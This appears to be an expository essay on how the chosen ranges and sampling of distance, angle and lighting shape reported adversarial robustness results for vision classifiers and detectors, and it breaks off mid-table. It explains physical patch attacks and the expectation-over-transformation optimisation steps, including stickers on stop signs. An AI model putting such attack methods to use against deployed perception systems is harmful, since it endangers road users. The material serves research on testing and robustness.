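# How the chosen ranges of lighting, pose and background affect adversarial robustness results

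## What a robustness test varies and what it counts

In computer vision, adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps giving correct answers when someone tampers with what its camera records. Researchers measure it by running the system on many pictures, changing details that should not affect the answer, and counting the failures. These details include angle, distance, lighting and background. The tester chooses how far each may vary, and that choice can move the reported failure rate most of the way from zero to 100 per cent.

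Most of the systems tested are image classifiers or object detectors. An image classifier takes a whole picture and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "washer". An object detector searches a scene and outputs a box, a label and a confidence score for each object it finds, so it can fail by missing an object as well as by mislabelling one. Both are usually neural networks trained on large sets of labelled pictures.

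An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually too slight for a person to notice, that an attacker computes so that the network's output is wrong. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversarial patch as a pattern that replaces one region of the image. The attacker can make the patch as conspicuous as necessary, print it and stick it on the object.

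### One sign, many pictures

As a car drives towards a stop sign, its camera photographs the sign dozens of times, first from 60 metres and last from 5. The view is almost head-on at first and then increasingly from the side, perhaps with a low sun behind the sign, or a hedge or shop window in the background. The right answer is "stop sign" every time, so angle, distance, light and background are nuisance variables, a term that Fawzi and Frossard (2016), in *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers*, use for any variation that leaves the true label unchanged. Soatto and Chiuso (2014) point out in *Visual Representations* that which variables are nuisances depends on the task. For example, a road crew's system that looks for signs knocked askew can't treat angle as a nuisance, because it has to detect the angle.

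The range is the set of values that the test allows a nuisance variable to take. There is no standard one. Three recent physical tests of patches, two of them aimed squarely at the detection of people, show the spread:

- *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) covers three angles, −30°, 0° and +30°, with 20 trials at each combination of angle and distance.
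- Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, went from 2 to 9 metres, 45° to either side and 20° up or down.
- *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) covers 3, 6 and 9 metres, five light levels and every direction from −90° to 90°.

A patch seen at 80° is inside the last of these ranges and outside the other two. The choice of range affects the score because, in the test that went out to 90°, defences against patches did worst within 30° of head-on, with detection scores 30 to 50 per cent lower than at other angles. Some ranges are not measured in metres or degrees. *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026), a study of robots, grades each nuisance variable in four levels of visual severity, but warns that the top level for lighting is not necessarily as hard as the top level for nearby clutter.

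A robustness test needs a sampling distribution as well as a range. The distribution sets how likely each value in the range is to be drawn, so two tests of the same classifier over the same range can give different failure rates. For example, a classifier might fail on every picture of the sign taken from beyond 40 metres and on none taken from nearer. If the test draws distances evenly between 5 and 60 metres, the failure rate is 36 per cent. If it instead draws evenly over the sign's apparent width over the same distances, which halves whenever the distance doubles, the rate is under 5 per cent.

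Let x be the input, here the sign, and let d be the perturbation or patch, with d = 0 when there is no attacker. One complete setting of the nuisance variables is t (for example, 30 metres, 20° to the left, overcast, hedge behind), drawn from a range T with sampling distribution p. F(d, t) = 1 if the system fails on x with perturbation d under conditions t, and 0 otherwise. In a physical test, d is applied first and t then acts on both the sign and d, so the patch shrinks and tilts along with the sign. An attacker who edits the pixels after the camera has captured them has an easier task, because the conditions no longer alter the perturbation.

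The tester also has to define failure in advance. For a classifier, failure might mean outputting any wrong label, or only the particular wrong label the attacker wanted. For a detector, it might mean missing the sign altogether.

### Who controls the conditions

Some tests set d = 0 and vary only t. The benchmark *OOD-CV-v2* (2023), for example, sorts natural photographs by six nuisance variables (object shape, 3D pose, texture, surrounding context, weather and occlusion) so that a tester can measure the effect of each separately. The benchmark involves no attacker, but the same test can also represent one who adds no perturbation and turns the object to whatever angle the system handles worst.

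Other tests fix an attack and vary the conditions around it. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) set up such a test for patches on traffic signs and other objects. The attacker designs the patch for one view and attaches it. The patch then stays the same while the camera's path, distance and angle change in ways the attacker does not fully control. They define the patch's operational envelope as the set of conditions under which it succeeds.

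With a real sign, an attacker picks the sign, the patch and perhaps a stretch of road where cars approach slowly, and the driver and the weather determine the rest. The tester, who controls none of this, picks T and p, which amounts to a claim about the conditions that the attacker, the driver and the weather could together produce.

### Two ways to count failures

The average failure rate is the probability of failure when both the input and the conditions come up at random:

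A(d) = Pr[ F(d, t) = 1 ], with x drawn from the test inputs and t drawn from p.

When F records the failure that the attacker intended, A(d) is the attack success rate over that distribution. The worst-case failure rate is the share of inputs for which at least one condition in the range causes failure:

W(d) = Pr[ F(d, t) = 1 for some t in T ], with x drawn from the test inputs.

W can't be smaller than A, because an input that fails under any condition counts in full towards W but counts towards A only in proportion to how often it fails. The gap can be large. If 100 signs are each tested under the same 100 equally likely conditions, and 100 of the 10,000 tests fail, A is 1 per cent. W is 100 per cent if each sign fails once, but only 1 per cent if all the failures fall on one sign.

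The appropriate measure depends on who controls the conditions. The average is the natural choice when nobody does, provided the test distribution p resembles the conditions the system meets in use, but it overstates robustness if an attacker can choose the conditions. Measures of probabilistic robustness fall between the average and the worst case because they tolerate a small share of failing conditions. Attackers face the same choice of measure when they design the perturbation d. Expectation over transformation (EOT), for example, optimises one perturbation to succeed on average over a chosen distribution of transformations.

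The average is also far easier to measure than the worst case. Fawzi and Frossard define their robustness score as the mean confidence that the classifier assigns to the correct label over random conditions. If each answer is instead scored as right or wrong, the score becomes 1 − A(0). Fawzi and Frossard show that ln(2/δ)/(2e²) randomly drawn images are enough to estimate the score to within e with probability 1 − δ. For an error of 5 percentage points and 95 per cent confidence, that is 738 images, however many nuisance variables the test varies. Random sampling gives no such guarantee for the worst case. A tester can run a worst-of-k search, which tries k random conditions on each input and keeps the worst, or step through a grid, but either method can miss a failure.

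### Failures that the attack did not cause

Systems also fail without an attack. At 60 metres a detector may miss a stop sign that has no patch on it, and a tester who counts that miss as a success for the patch is measuring the effect of distance. Bagley and colleagues saw this in their laboratory, where they placed life-sized cardboard cut-outs of celebrities in front of a camera and displayed the patches on a screen. As the camera moved back, the cut-outs generally became harder to detect even without a patch.

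So the tester should run everything twice, with and without the attack, and subtract. The attack gain is

G = A(d) − A(0),

with the same failure, range and sampling distribution in both terms. Yuan and Zhang compute it separately within each band of conditions. They use it for attacks that aim at any wrong label or at a missed detection, and report the raw success rate for attacks that aim at one chosen label, presumably because a clean stop sign seldom comes out as, say, "speed limit 80" by accident.

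Instead of subtracting the miss rate without the attack, the survey by Wei and colleagues defines the attack success rate over only those objects that the system got right without the attack. Suppose a detector misses the bare sign in 30 frames out of 100 and the patched sign in 45, including the original 30. The raw success rate is 45 per cent, subtraction gives a gain of 15 percentage points, and the filtered rate is 15 out of 70, or 21 per cent. All three figures describe the test accurately, but the raw rate on its own is very weak evidence of the patch's effect.

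The baseline "without the attack" also needs defining, because covering part of a person with a patch makes that person harder to detect whatever the pattern. Bagley and colleagues therefore included patches of random noise. In their digital test, they pasted patches onto photographs of people and measured average precision, a detection score that drops with misses and false alarms and that they set at 100 for the clean pictures. On YOLOv2, the detector they had designed their patches against, one of their patches cut the score to 22.2, while random noise cut it only to 92.2. On DETR, which has a different design, the same patch cut the score to 48.9 and noise cut it to 77.7. Noise alone accounts for more than two fifths of the patch's apparent damage to DETR. A meaningless patch of the same size seems a better baseline than a clean picture, where it is practical to test one.

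### The printed photographs of 2016

An early experiment on whether adversarial perturbations survive outside the computer raised all of these issues, mostly without naming them. Earlier attacks on neural networks had assumed that the attacker feeds pixels straight into the model. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) instead printed adversarial images and gave the model photographs of the prints.

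"Adversarial examples in the physical world" reports an experiment on Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection. The researchers perturbed pictures to fool the classifier, printed clean and perturbed versions on an office printer, and photographed the sheets with a hand-held mobile phone. They then cropped the pictures out automatically and ran the classifier on the crops. Each setting used 102 randomly chosen images. The limit on the perturbation, ε, is the most any pixel value may change on a scale of 0 to 255. The "fast" attack takes a single step of size ε in the direction that raises the classifier's error. The "basic iterative" attack takes many small steps of the same kind, and the "least-likely class" attack takes many small steps towards the label the classifier rates least probable.

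The attack gain is the accuracy on clean pictures minus the accuracy on perturbed ones, calculated both before and after the pictures are photographed. The last column gives the paper's own measure, the destruction rate. This is the share of images that the network got right again once they were photographed, among those it got right when clean and wrong when perturbed.

| Attack | Gain on digital files (points) | Gain on photographs (points) | Destruction rate |
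|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, ε = 16 | 49.0 | 43.4 | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative, ε = 16 | 53.0 | 23.9 | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class, ε = 16 | 78.4 | 11.1 | 72.2% |
| Least-likely class, ε = 4 | 70.6 | 1.0 | 90.3% |

Photographing the images almost completely reverses the ranking of the attacks. The crudest attack still works, while the refined ones, which depend on exact pixel values, mostly fail. The bottom row also shows why testers should subtract the error rate on clean photographs. The classifier got 24.2 per cent of those perturbed photographs wrong, but it also got 23.2 per cent of the clean ones wrong, so the attack added only 1 point. With about a hundred images per setting, Fawzi and Frossard's bound allows an error of some 14 points on a single rate and 27 on a difference, so the 43-point gain is well outside that margin and the 1-point gain is indistinguishable from zero.

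These numbers also depend on how failure is defined. Under the fast attack at ε = 16, the correct label was not ranked first in 64 per cent of the photographs but was outside the top five in only 32 per cent.

Kurakin and colleagues also let the attacker choose the inputs, keeping only images on which the digital attack had already succeeded with high confidence. For the fast attack at ε = 16, this raised the failure rate on photographs to 95 per cent. For the basic iterative attack it had the opposite effect, raising accuracy on the perturbed photographs from 49 to 60 per cent. Their explanation is that digital attacks that succeed with very high confidence often depend on fine adjustments that printing and photographing destroy.

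"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" deliberately left light, angle and distance loosely controlled to introduce "nuisance variability", but did not seek out extremes. The photos were taken in normal indoor light with the camera pointed roughly straight at the page, and the cropping software used QR codes in the corners of each sheet to correct part of the remaining tilt. The range T was therefore narrow, and nobody recorded its limits in degrees or metres.

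They varied some conditions one at a time in software, on 1,000 images at ε = 16. Changing brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5 per cent of the fast and basic iterative attacks and fewer than 20 per cent of the least-likely class attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid as many as 80 to 90 per cent of the iterative attacks. A tester who varied only brightness and contrast would have reported that most of these attacks survive.

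## How the range changes the average failure rate

Widening the range can raise or lower the average failure rate, depending on whether the system fails more or less often under the added conditions than it did on average in the narrow range. The worst-case failure rate can't fall, because the wide range still contains every condition in the narrow one.

### Two invented examples

Suppose an attacker sticks a patch on a stop sign. A detector that never misses the bare sign misses the patched one in 60 per cent of views within 15° of head-on and in 30 per cent of views between 15° and 45°. Beyond 45°, the patch is so nearly edge-on that it has no effect. The tester samples viewing angles uniformly, up to the same limit on either side of head-on. With a limit of 15°, the average failure rate is 60 per cent. With a limit of 45°, a third of the views fall within 15° and two thirds outside it,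 so the average is (60 + 2 × 30)/3 = 40 per cent. With a limit of 90°, half the views fall beyond 45°, where the patch has no effect, so the average drops to 20 per cent.

Now suppose there is no attack, but a different detector often misses signs seen from the side. It misses none within 15°, 10 per cent between 15° and 45°, and 60 per cent beyond 45°. The same arithmetic gives averages of 0, about 7 and about 33 per cent.

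Most real tests of patches mix the two effects, because how well the patch works and how often the detector fails without it both vary with the angle. If the patch is used against the weaker detector and, in each band, spoils the same share as before of the views in which that detector would otherwise have found the sign, the miss rates in the three bands are 60, 37 and 60 per cent.

| Range of angles | Patch, detector otherwise perfect | No patch, weaker detector | Patch, weaker detector | Attack gain on weaker detector (points) |
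|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±15° | 60% | 0% | 60% | 60 |
| ±45° | 40% | 7% | 45% | 38 |
| ±90° | 20% | 33% | 52% | 19 |

On the weaker detector, the raw failure rate falls and then rises, while the attack gain falls throughout. The patch does nothing from the side, but anyone who saw only the raw rates for ±45° and ±90° would conclude that it works well there.

There is a simple rule behind the table. Let f(a) be the failure rate at angle a, the same on both sides, and let A(r) be the average over angles drawn evenly up to r. Then

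A(r) = (1/r) ∫ f(a) da, with a running from 0 to r,

and the slope of the average is

dA/dr = (f(r) − A(r)) / r.

Widening the range raises the average failure rate whenever the failure rate at the edge is above the average so far, even if the failure rate is already falling. Because of the division by r, the average over a wide range changes slowly as the range is extended.

The range can also change which patch ranks higher. A second patch that causes failure in 40 per cent of views at every angle has a lower average failure rate than the patch in the first column over ±15°, the same rate over ±45° and twice the rate over ±90°. A paper that reports only one of these ranges could therefore accurately rank either patch higher, depending on the range.

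### Weights, units and combinations

Even with a fixed range, a tester can change the average failure rate by changing how angles are sampled. Suppose the sign stands 3 metres to the side of a car's path and faces straight down the road. The camera sees it from 3° off head-on at 60 metres and from 31° at 5 metres, and the angle doesn't pass 15° until the car is 11 metres away. At constant speed, the car spends 89 per cent of the approach within 15°. If the tester weights each angle by driving time, the patch makes the otherwise perfect detector fail in 57 per cent of views. If the car instead brakes steadily to a stop 5 metres from the sign, it spends a third of its time beyond 15° and the rate is 50 per cent. Sampling angles evenly between 3° and 31° gives a rate of 43 per cent.

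A fixed grid of test points is also a sampling distribution. Testing at −30°, 0° and 30° gives a third of the weight to the head-on view and none to the angles between these three. The same patch scores 40 per cent on that grid and 45 per cent on angles drawn uniformly from −30° to 30°.

Units matter for similar reasons. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) design patches for the edges of traffic signs and vary the brightness of their training pictures by multiplying every pixel by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, a dark pixel of 0.1 ends up between 0.08 and 0.12. Another tester might add a number between −0.2 and 0.2 to every pixel, which would put the same dark pixel anywhere from 0, where the scale stops, to 0.3. Both testers could write "brightness varied by up to 20 per cent", but adding can erase the dark parts of a patch,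 while multiplying barely changes them. Multiplying is roughly what happens when a lamp gets brighter, and adding is closer to the effect of haze or glare on the lens.

Even with the units settled, a tester has to decide what counts as an equal step. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (Biton, Shams and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on detectors that project patches onto objects in a room lit at 100, 200 and 400 lux (the unit for light falling on a surface). Each level is double the one before, so the levels are evenly spaced if one counts doublings. A tester who drew lux values evenly between 100 and 400 would run two thirds of the trials above 200 lux.

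Even when the ranges stay the same, the average failure rate also depends on how many conditions change at once and which settings occur together. For example, suppose a detector fails only when the light is dim and the view is more than 30° from head-on. Half of the angles in the range are beyond 30°, and a quarter of the light settings are dim. Varying only the angle in bright light, or only the light with a head-on view, produces no failures. Varying both independently gives a failure rate of 12.5 per cent. The rate rises to 25 per cent if dim light occurs only with angles beyond 30°, and falls to zero if the two never occur together.

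Conditions on a road are seldom independent. For the sign 3 metres off the car's path, the distance fixes the angle. A test that draws distance and angle independently will eventually pair 60 metres with 31°, which puts the car 36 metres to the side of the sign. Independent draws also make it rare for several conditions to be extreme at once. In designing their patches, Ji and colleagues draw rotation, size, brightness and contrast independently and evenly, so all four land in the outermost fifth of their ranges about once in 600 draws. A patch that failed every time this happened would barely change the average.

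### Four recent physical tests

Four physical tests from 2025 and 2026 differ in nearly all of these choices. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compares defences against patches that hide people. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* introduces TriPatch, which volunteers wore in front of a camera. Ji and colleagues printed pictures of altered traffic signs and photographed them with a phone. Biton and colleagues projected patches onto a model car.

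| Test | Target | Distances | Angles | Light | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* | People, 30 patches | 3, 6, 9 m | −90° to 90° | Five levels, numbered 1 to 5 | 540 frames in all |
| *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* | People, 24 cm patch | 0.5, 1, 1.5 m | −30°, 0°, 30° | Not varied | 20 trials per combination |
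| Ji and colleagues | Signs on A4 paper | 0.5, 1, 1.5 m | −15°, 0°, 15° | Daylight | 18 photographs per type of sign, over nine combinations |
| Biton and colleagues | Model car, 33 cm long | 0.5, 1, 1.5 m | −20°, 0°, 20° | 100, 200, 400 lux | One run per combination, 81 with three projectors |

Three of the tests use the same distances but show different trends. The sign patches become less successful as the camera moves back. TriPatch is strongest at 1 to 1.5 metres. With the projected patches, the median reduction in the detector's confidence rises from 0.65 per cent at 0.5 metres to 15.91 per cent at 1 metre and 76.53 per cent at 1.5 metres.

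One reason is that the targets in the three tests are at different scales, so the same distance in metres isn't equivalent. A sign on A4 paper is at most 21 centimetres wide, so at 1.5 metres it looks as large as a 60-centimetre road sign at a little over 4 metres. The model car at 1.5 metres looks about as large as a real car at 20 metres. The people are life-sized. If the researchers had recorded distance as the target's apparent size in the picture, the three ranges would clearly differ.

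Moving the camera back also blurs the pattern of the patch, which weakens the attack, and makes the target harder to detect. Biton and colleagues report that beyond 1.5 metres the detector didn't find the model car at all, with or without a patch. In another of their experiments, with the camera head-on at 1.5 metres, the detector's confidence was around 1 for the bare car and 0.96 with a printed patch. If the range is extended to 2 metres, the raw failure rate at that distance is 100 per cent, but the attack gain is zero. Ji and colleagues avoided this problem by checking that all four of their classifiers recognised every unaltered sign from every position, so their success rate of 78.3 per cent against the classifier they had designed the patches for is entirely attack gain.

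*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* treats strong results at 1 to 1.5 metres as evidence that the patch is robust to distance, and describes 1.5 metres as far range for surveillance. The nearest camera position in the defence study is 3 metres, so the two ranges don't overlap. In that study the attacks weakened with distance, and the average precision for people wearing patches rose from 60 to 85 per cent by 9 metres. (The study's text describes this trend as starting from 0 metres, although 3 is the shortest distance tested.) The patches differ, so this doesn't refute the claim for TriPatch. Still, a 24-centimetre patch covers one thirty-sixth as much of the picture at 9 metres as at 1.5 metres, and I see nothing in the results at 1 to 1.5 metres to suggest that it would still work at 9.

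**Angle.** Ji and colleagues find about the same success at all three of their angles and call the attack robust to changes of view, but they tested no further than 15° to either side. The invented patch at the start of this section would also look steady over that range, but it loses half its strength just outside it. The projected patches reduced confidence by a median of 45.49 per cent head-on, but by only 10.51 per cent at 20° to one side and 6.34 per cent at 20° to the other. The TriPatch paper describes success at 30° as only "acceptable".

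Researchers who propose defences have the opposite incentive. Defences did worst within 30° of head-on, so testing over a wide range raises their average score. For example, a defence that scores 80 at wide angles and 40 per cent less, or 48, within 30° would have a plain average of 69 over ±90° but 48 over TriPatch's ±30°.

Biton and colleagues state that their method is "robust to varying lighting conditions". The median reduction in confidence was 12.67 per cent at 100 lux, 10.56 at 200 and 8.86 at 400, and their statistical test gave a probability of 0.33 that differences this large would arise by chance. But the same analysis gave 0.11 for angle, also above the usual threshold of 0.05, even though the median reduction fell by more than three quarters as the angle changed. Since the test did not confirm a drop of that size, its result for lighting is poor evidence that lighting has no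 effect.

The range of 100 to 400 lux is also narrow. It is typical of indoor lighting, while outdoor daylight often exceeds 10,000 lux. A projected image is harder to see on a brightly lit object, so the claim seems unlikely to hold in full sun. In Biton and colleagues' outdoor tests, the projector cut the detector's confidence from 0.95 to 0 for a parked car and to 0.39 for a stop sign, but they didn't vary the light in a controlled way. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, printed patches became less effective as the light grew stronger. That paper numbers its five light levels without giving lux values, so it's unclear whether 100 to 400 lux would span all five or fall within one.

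A more basic problem with using the projector results to measure robustness is that each patch was tested only in the conditions it was tailored to. In each run, the system repeatedly projected a patch, photographed the scene and adjusted the patch, all at one distance, angle and light level. The 81 runs therefore produced 81 different patches, and the results measure how well an attacker can adapt to known conditions. They don't show whether a patch made at 100 lux still works at 400. Yuan and Zhang address this kind of question by holding one patch fixed and changing the view.

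### How much data stands behind each point

Biton and colleagues ran each combination of conditions once, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the conditions from noise between pictures. When they photographed an unchanging scene every 30 seconds, 78 per cent of the pixels differed, on average, from one picture to the next.

TriPatch's twenty trials per combination are much better, but the margin of error on a success rate near one half is still about 22 percentage points. Pooling the three angles gives 60 trials at each distance and a margin of about 13 points, so a modest difference between 1 metre and 1.5 metres could easily be chance. If Ji and colleagues spread the 18 photographs evenly, they have two of each type of sign per combination, so their trends also depend on pooling, in this case across signs.

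The defence study has 30 patches and 540 frames, or 18 frames per patch. Three distances and five light levels make 15 combinations at each angle, so the researchers can't have photographed every patch under every combination. The results for distance, light and angle must each pool frames across the other two conditions. The curve for angle is therefore an average over the chosen distances and light levels, and could have had a different shape if the cameras had stood at 1 metre instead of 3.

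### A laboratory protocol

Bagley and colleagues complain that researchers often test physical attacks unsystematically. Many papers show a few photographs of successes, so readers can't tell how often the patch fails. Others give a success rate over video frames, but the wearer's pose, the background and the light change from one video to the next, so the rates for two patches aren't comparable.

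They use cardboard cut-outs and a screen to address this. A cut-out's pose and clothing stay the same, and the screen shows each patch in the same position, at the same size and in the same light. For each patch, they record a video, take the detector's highest detection score in each frame and average these scores. They do the same with a black screen and with random noise to get a baseline at every distance and angle. They repeat the procedure for six cut-outs.

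The results were irregular even under this much control. The effect of the patches generally shrank with distance, but with large spikes in places. Bagley and colleagues expected the attack to be strongest head-on and to weaken steadily to either side. This was only roughly true, and some patches still worked at extreme angles. When real people wore or held the patches, most changes of position and rotation stopped them from working. The researchers also ran physical tests on detectors the patches weren't designed for, but left out the results because they were "not good enough to be reported". This omission is unfortunate because the field lacks a record of where patches fail, and the researchers themselves object to isolated success stories.

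The protocol holds the light constant, so it can't measure the effect of lighting changes, and a glowing screen doesn't darken with the room as a printed patch would. An average score also differs from a failure rate. A patch that lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.6 in every frame causes no failures if the detector reports anything above 0.5.

The main advantage of Bagley and colleagues' study is that it gives separate results for each distance and angle, alongside the baselines. A reader who cares about a different range can therefore weight each band's failure rate by how often that band will occur and work out a new average. The spikes in the results make it risky to estimate failure rates at distances between those they tested.

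## Expectation over transformation

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues published *No Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*. They had photographed physical copies of adversarially altered stop signs from different distances and angles, and object detectors still recognised the signs in most of the pictures. They argued that a perturbation works only when the sign appears in the picture at roughly the size the attacker computed it for, so a car driving up to the sign would misread it over a short stretch of road at most. The objection was fair, because Kurakin and colleagues had pointed their camera almost straight at the page, while a moving car sees a sign from many other positions.

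Two other groups released more alarming results the same month. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation (EOT), which designs a single perturbation for a range of views. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, altered road signs and photographed them from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away and up to 60° to the side, then filmed them from a car that started about 250 feet (76 metres) away. Neither group fully answered the objection, because both attacked image classifiers, while Lu and colleagues had tested detectors, which have to find the sign in the scene first.

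### How the method works

An ordinary attack starts from one picture x, such as a photo of a sign, and a target label y*, the wrong answer the attacker wants. With access to the classifier's internals, the attacker looks for a small perturbation d that makes log P(y* | x + d) as large as possible, where P is the probability the classifier assigns to the label. This calculation does not measure whether d still works when the sign is turned or appears smaller.

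EOT puts the viewing conditions inside the calculation. Let t(x) be the picture that reaches the classifier under conditions t. The attacker chooses a range T and a sampling distribution p, then solves

maximise over d: E[ log P(y* | t(x + d)) ], with t drawn from p,

subject to E[ D(t(x + d), t(x)) ] < ε,

where E is the average over random draws of t, D measures how different two pictures look, and ε is the limit on that difference. Kurakin and colleagues limited the change to the stored pixels. Here the limit applies to the average change in the pictures the classifier receives. The distinction matters most for 3D objects, where d alters the texture, the coloured skin wrapped around the shape. A patch of texture that the camera rarely sees adds little to the average, and a change can be glaring in a few views if it is faint in the rest.

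In practice Athalye and colleagues replace the hard limit with a penalty and maximise E[ log P − λD ]. They compute D in LAB, a colour space in which equal distances look about equally different to a person. A larger λ gives a fainter perturbation. The optimisation then repeats five steps:

1. Draw a batch of conditions t from p.
2. Compute the picture t(x + d) for each.
3. Run the classifier on each picture and work out how log P − λD would change with every pixel of d.
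4. Average these slopes over the batch, move d a little in the direction that raises the total, and clip any impossible colours.
5. Draw new conditions and start again.

Step 3 works only if the attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the transformed picture. For flat pictures this is easy, because rescaling, rotating or brightening a picture can be written as t(x) = Ax + b, for some matrix A and constant b. For a 3D object in a given pose, each pixel of the rendered picture is also a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the same formula applies, but the weights must be recalculated for every pose. This is slow, so Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 poses and reused up to 80 per cent of them from one step to the next.

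The new random transformations drawn in step 5 keep the perturbation from fitting only a handful of views. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) modified an earlier method that fixed its set of transformations before optimisation, and instead drew a new random batch at every step. Over 3,000 steps, batches of 32 transformations covered 96,000 different views. With this change, batches of 32 did about as well as batches of 256.

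Random transformations are also a popular defence. The defender randomly shifts or resizes each picture before classifying it, hoping to disrupt the perturbation. An attacker using EOT can add the defender's random changes to T.

Athalye and colleagues measure success by adversariality, the probability that the classifier outputs the target label under conditions drawn from p. This is the average failure rate A(d), with F = 1 only for the target label. EOT maximises the target label's average log probability instead, because whether a label comes top is all-or-nothing and provides no useful gradient. The two measures usually rise together, but they can rank perturbations differently. For example, one perturbation might give the target label a probability of 0.99 in 90 per cent of views and 0.0001 in the rest, while another, equally visible, gives it 0.45 in every view, always behind a rival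 label at 0.5. The first succeeds in 90 per cent of views and the second in none, yet the second has the higher average log probability, −0.80 against −0.93, because the logarithm heavily penalises views in which the target label is almost ruled out.

### Ranges and results

Athalye and colleagues attacked Inception v3, which Kurakin and colleagues had also used, and chose the target labels at random. They published their ranges in full. Brightness and colour are on a scale from 0 to 1, and figures in brackets are standard deviations in percentage points.

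| | Flat images | Simulated 3D objects | 3D-printed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | −22.5° to 22.5° | Any | Any |
| Size or distance | Scale 0.9 to 1.4 | Distance 2.5 to 3.0 | Distance 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Brightness, added | −0.05 to 0.05 | None listed | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Brightness, multiplied | None listed | None listed | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Error in each colour channel | None listed | None listed | −0.15 to 0.15 added, 0.7 to 1.3 multiplied |
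| Amount of data | 1,000 images, 1,000 random settings each | 200 pairs of object and target, 100 random poses each | 2 objects, 100 photographs each |
| Unaltered version classified correctly | 70.0% (36.4) | 68.8% (31.2) | 100% |
| Altered version given target label | 96.4% (4.4) | 83.4% (21.7) | Turtle 82%, baseball 59% |
| Altered version classified correctly | 0.9% (2.0) | 1.1% (3.1) | Turtle 2%, baseball 10% |

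For the printed objects, the ranges are those of the design only. The target was "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball.

The correct-classification rows are needed to calculate the attack gain when any wrong answer counts as a failure. The classifier mislabelled the altered flat images 99.1 per cent of the time and the unaltered ones 30.0 per cent of the time, a gain of 69 points. The gain for the simulated objects is 68 points. If only the target label counts, nearly the whole success rate is gain, because the classifier gave unaltered pictures that label only 0.01 per cent of the time. Inception v3 gets 78.0 per cent of ImageNet pictures right without any transformation, so most of its errors on the unaltered flat images probably come from its ordinary weaknesses rather than the range of transformations.

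The failure rate for the printed objects also depends on how failure is defined. Of the 18 photographs in which the turtle was not classified as a rifle, 16 still got a wrong label, most commonly "revolver". A security camera that looks for weapons would raise a false alarm for either label. If any wrong label counts as a failure, the classifier failed on 98 per cent of the turtle photographs and 90 per cent of the baseball photographs.

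### Distance, spread and the walk around the turtle

These results are strong on viewing angle but weak on distance, which Lu and colleagues had stressed. The simulated camera moved between 2.5 and 3.0 units from the object, so the object's apparent size varied by a factor of only 1.2. A sign's apparent size changes by that much as a car drives from 12 metres away to 10, whereas an approach from 60 metres to 5 changes it twelvefold. The scale range for the flat images is a little wider, equivalent to driving from 14 metres to 9. The flat images were also rotated only within the plane of the picture, like a sign hanging crooked on its post, which leaves out the foreshortening that a camera sees from the side. The 96.4 per cent therefore does not measure robustness to oblique views, and only the 3D experiments answer that part of the objection.

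The 83.4 per cent is an average over 200 pairs of object and target label. The standard deviation is 21.7 points, and the random choice of 100 poses would account for only about 4, so the pairs really did differ. Different distributions could produce about the same mean and standard deviation. For example, 176 pairs could have succeeded in 91.5 per cent of poses and the other 24 in 24.5 per cent, or 126 pairs could have succeeded in every pose and the other 74 in 55 per cent. The attack would fail in most poses for about one pair in eight in the first case, but for none in the second. Athalye and colleagues report a "long left tail", which seems to fit the first case better.

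For the printed objects, a person walked around each one, moving the camera up and down, and took 100 photographs. Athalye and colleagues explain in a footnote that they don't call the viewpoints random, because nobody drew them from a defined distribution. The 82 per cent success rate is therefore an average over an unknown distribution of viewpoints. Suppose the turtle fooled the classifier in 95 per cent of views from the side and 40 per cent of views from above. A photographer who took 76 of the 100 pictures from the side would get 82 per cent, and one who split them evenly would get 68. The usual margin of error, about 8 points for 82 out of 100, doesn't cover this difference because it assumes random draws.

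Athalye and colleagues also state that EOT gives no guarantees for views outside the chosen distribution. It gives none for individual views inside it either, since the method only raises an average. They show three photographs of the turtle in very different light, all classified as "rifle". Their design range for light is wide and includes both multiplying brightness by up to 2 and adding to it, which is roughly like allowing for a brighter lamp and for glare. But three photographs are only an illustration, and the team didn't measure success separately by light level.

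### Stickers on a real stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues doubted that synthetic transformations capture everything that happens to a real sign. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations, also averages over conditions, but it draws many of its samples from photographs of the sign at different distances, angles and light levels, and adds synthetic cropping and brightness changes. It confines the perturbation to chosen regions of the sign, so that the result can pass for graffiti, and penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The photographs include effects that are hard to model, but they also make the design range harder to state, because it depends on the conditions they happened to capture.

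Their laboratory test had 15 camera positions. Five were at 5 feet, at angles from 0° to 60°. Three were at 10 feet, at angles up to 30°, and two each were at 15 and 20 feet, at angles up to 15°. The other three, at 25, 30 and 40 feet, were head-on. They tested two classifiers of their own. LISA-CNN was trained on American signs, and GTSRB-CNN was trained on German signs with American stop signs substituted. They counted a success only if the classifier labeled the clean sign correctly from the same position. The table, compiled from their published results, shows the number of positions at each distance where the classifier output the target label.

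| Attack | 5 ft (5 positions) | 10 ft (3) | 15 to 40 ft (7) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign covered by a poster, LISA-CNN | 5 | 3 | 7 | 100% |
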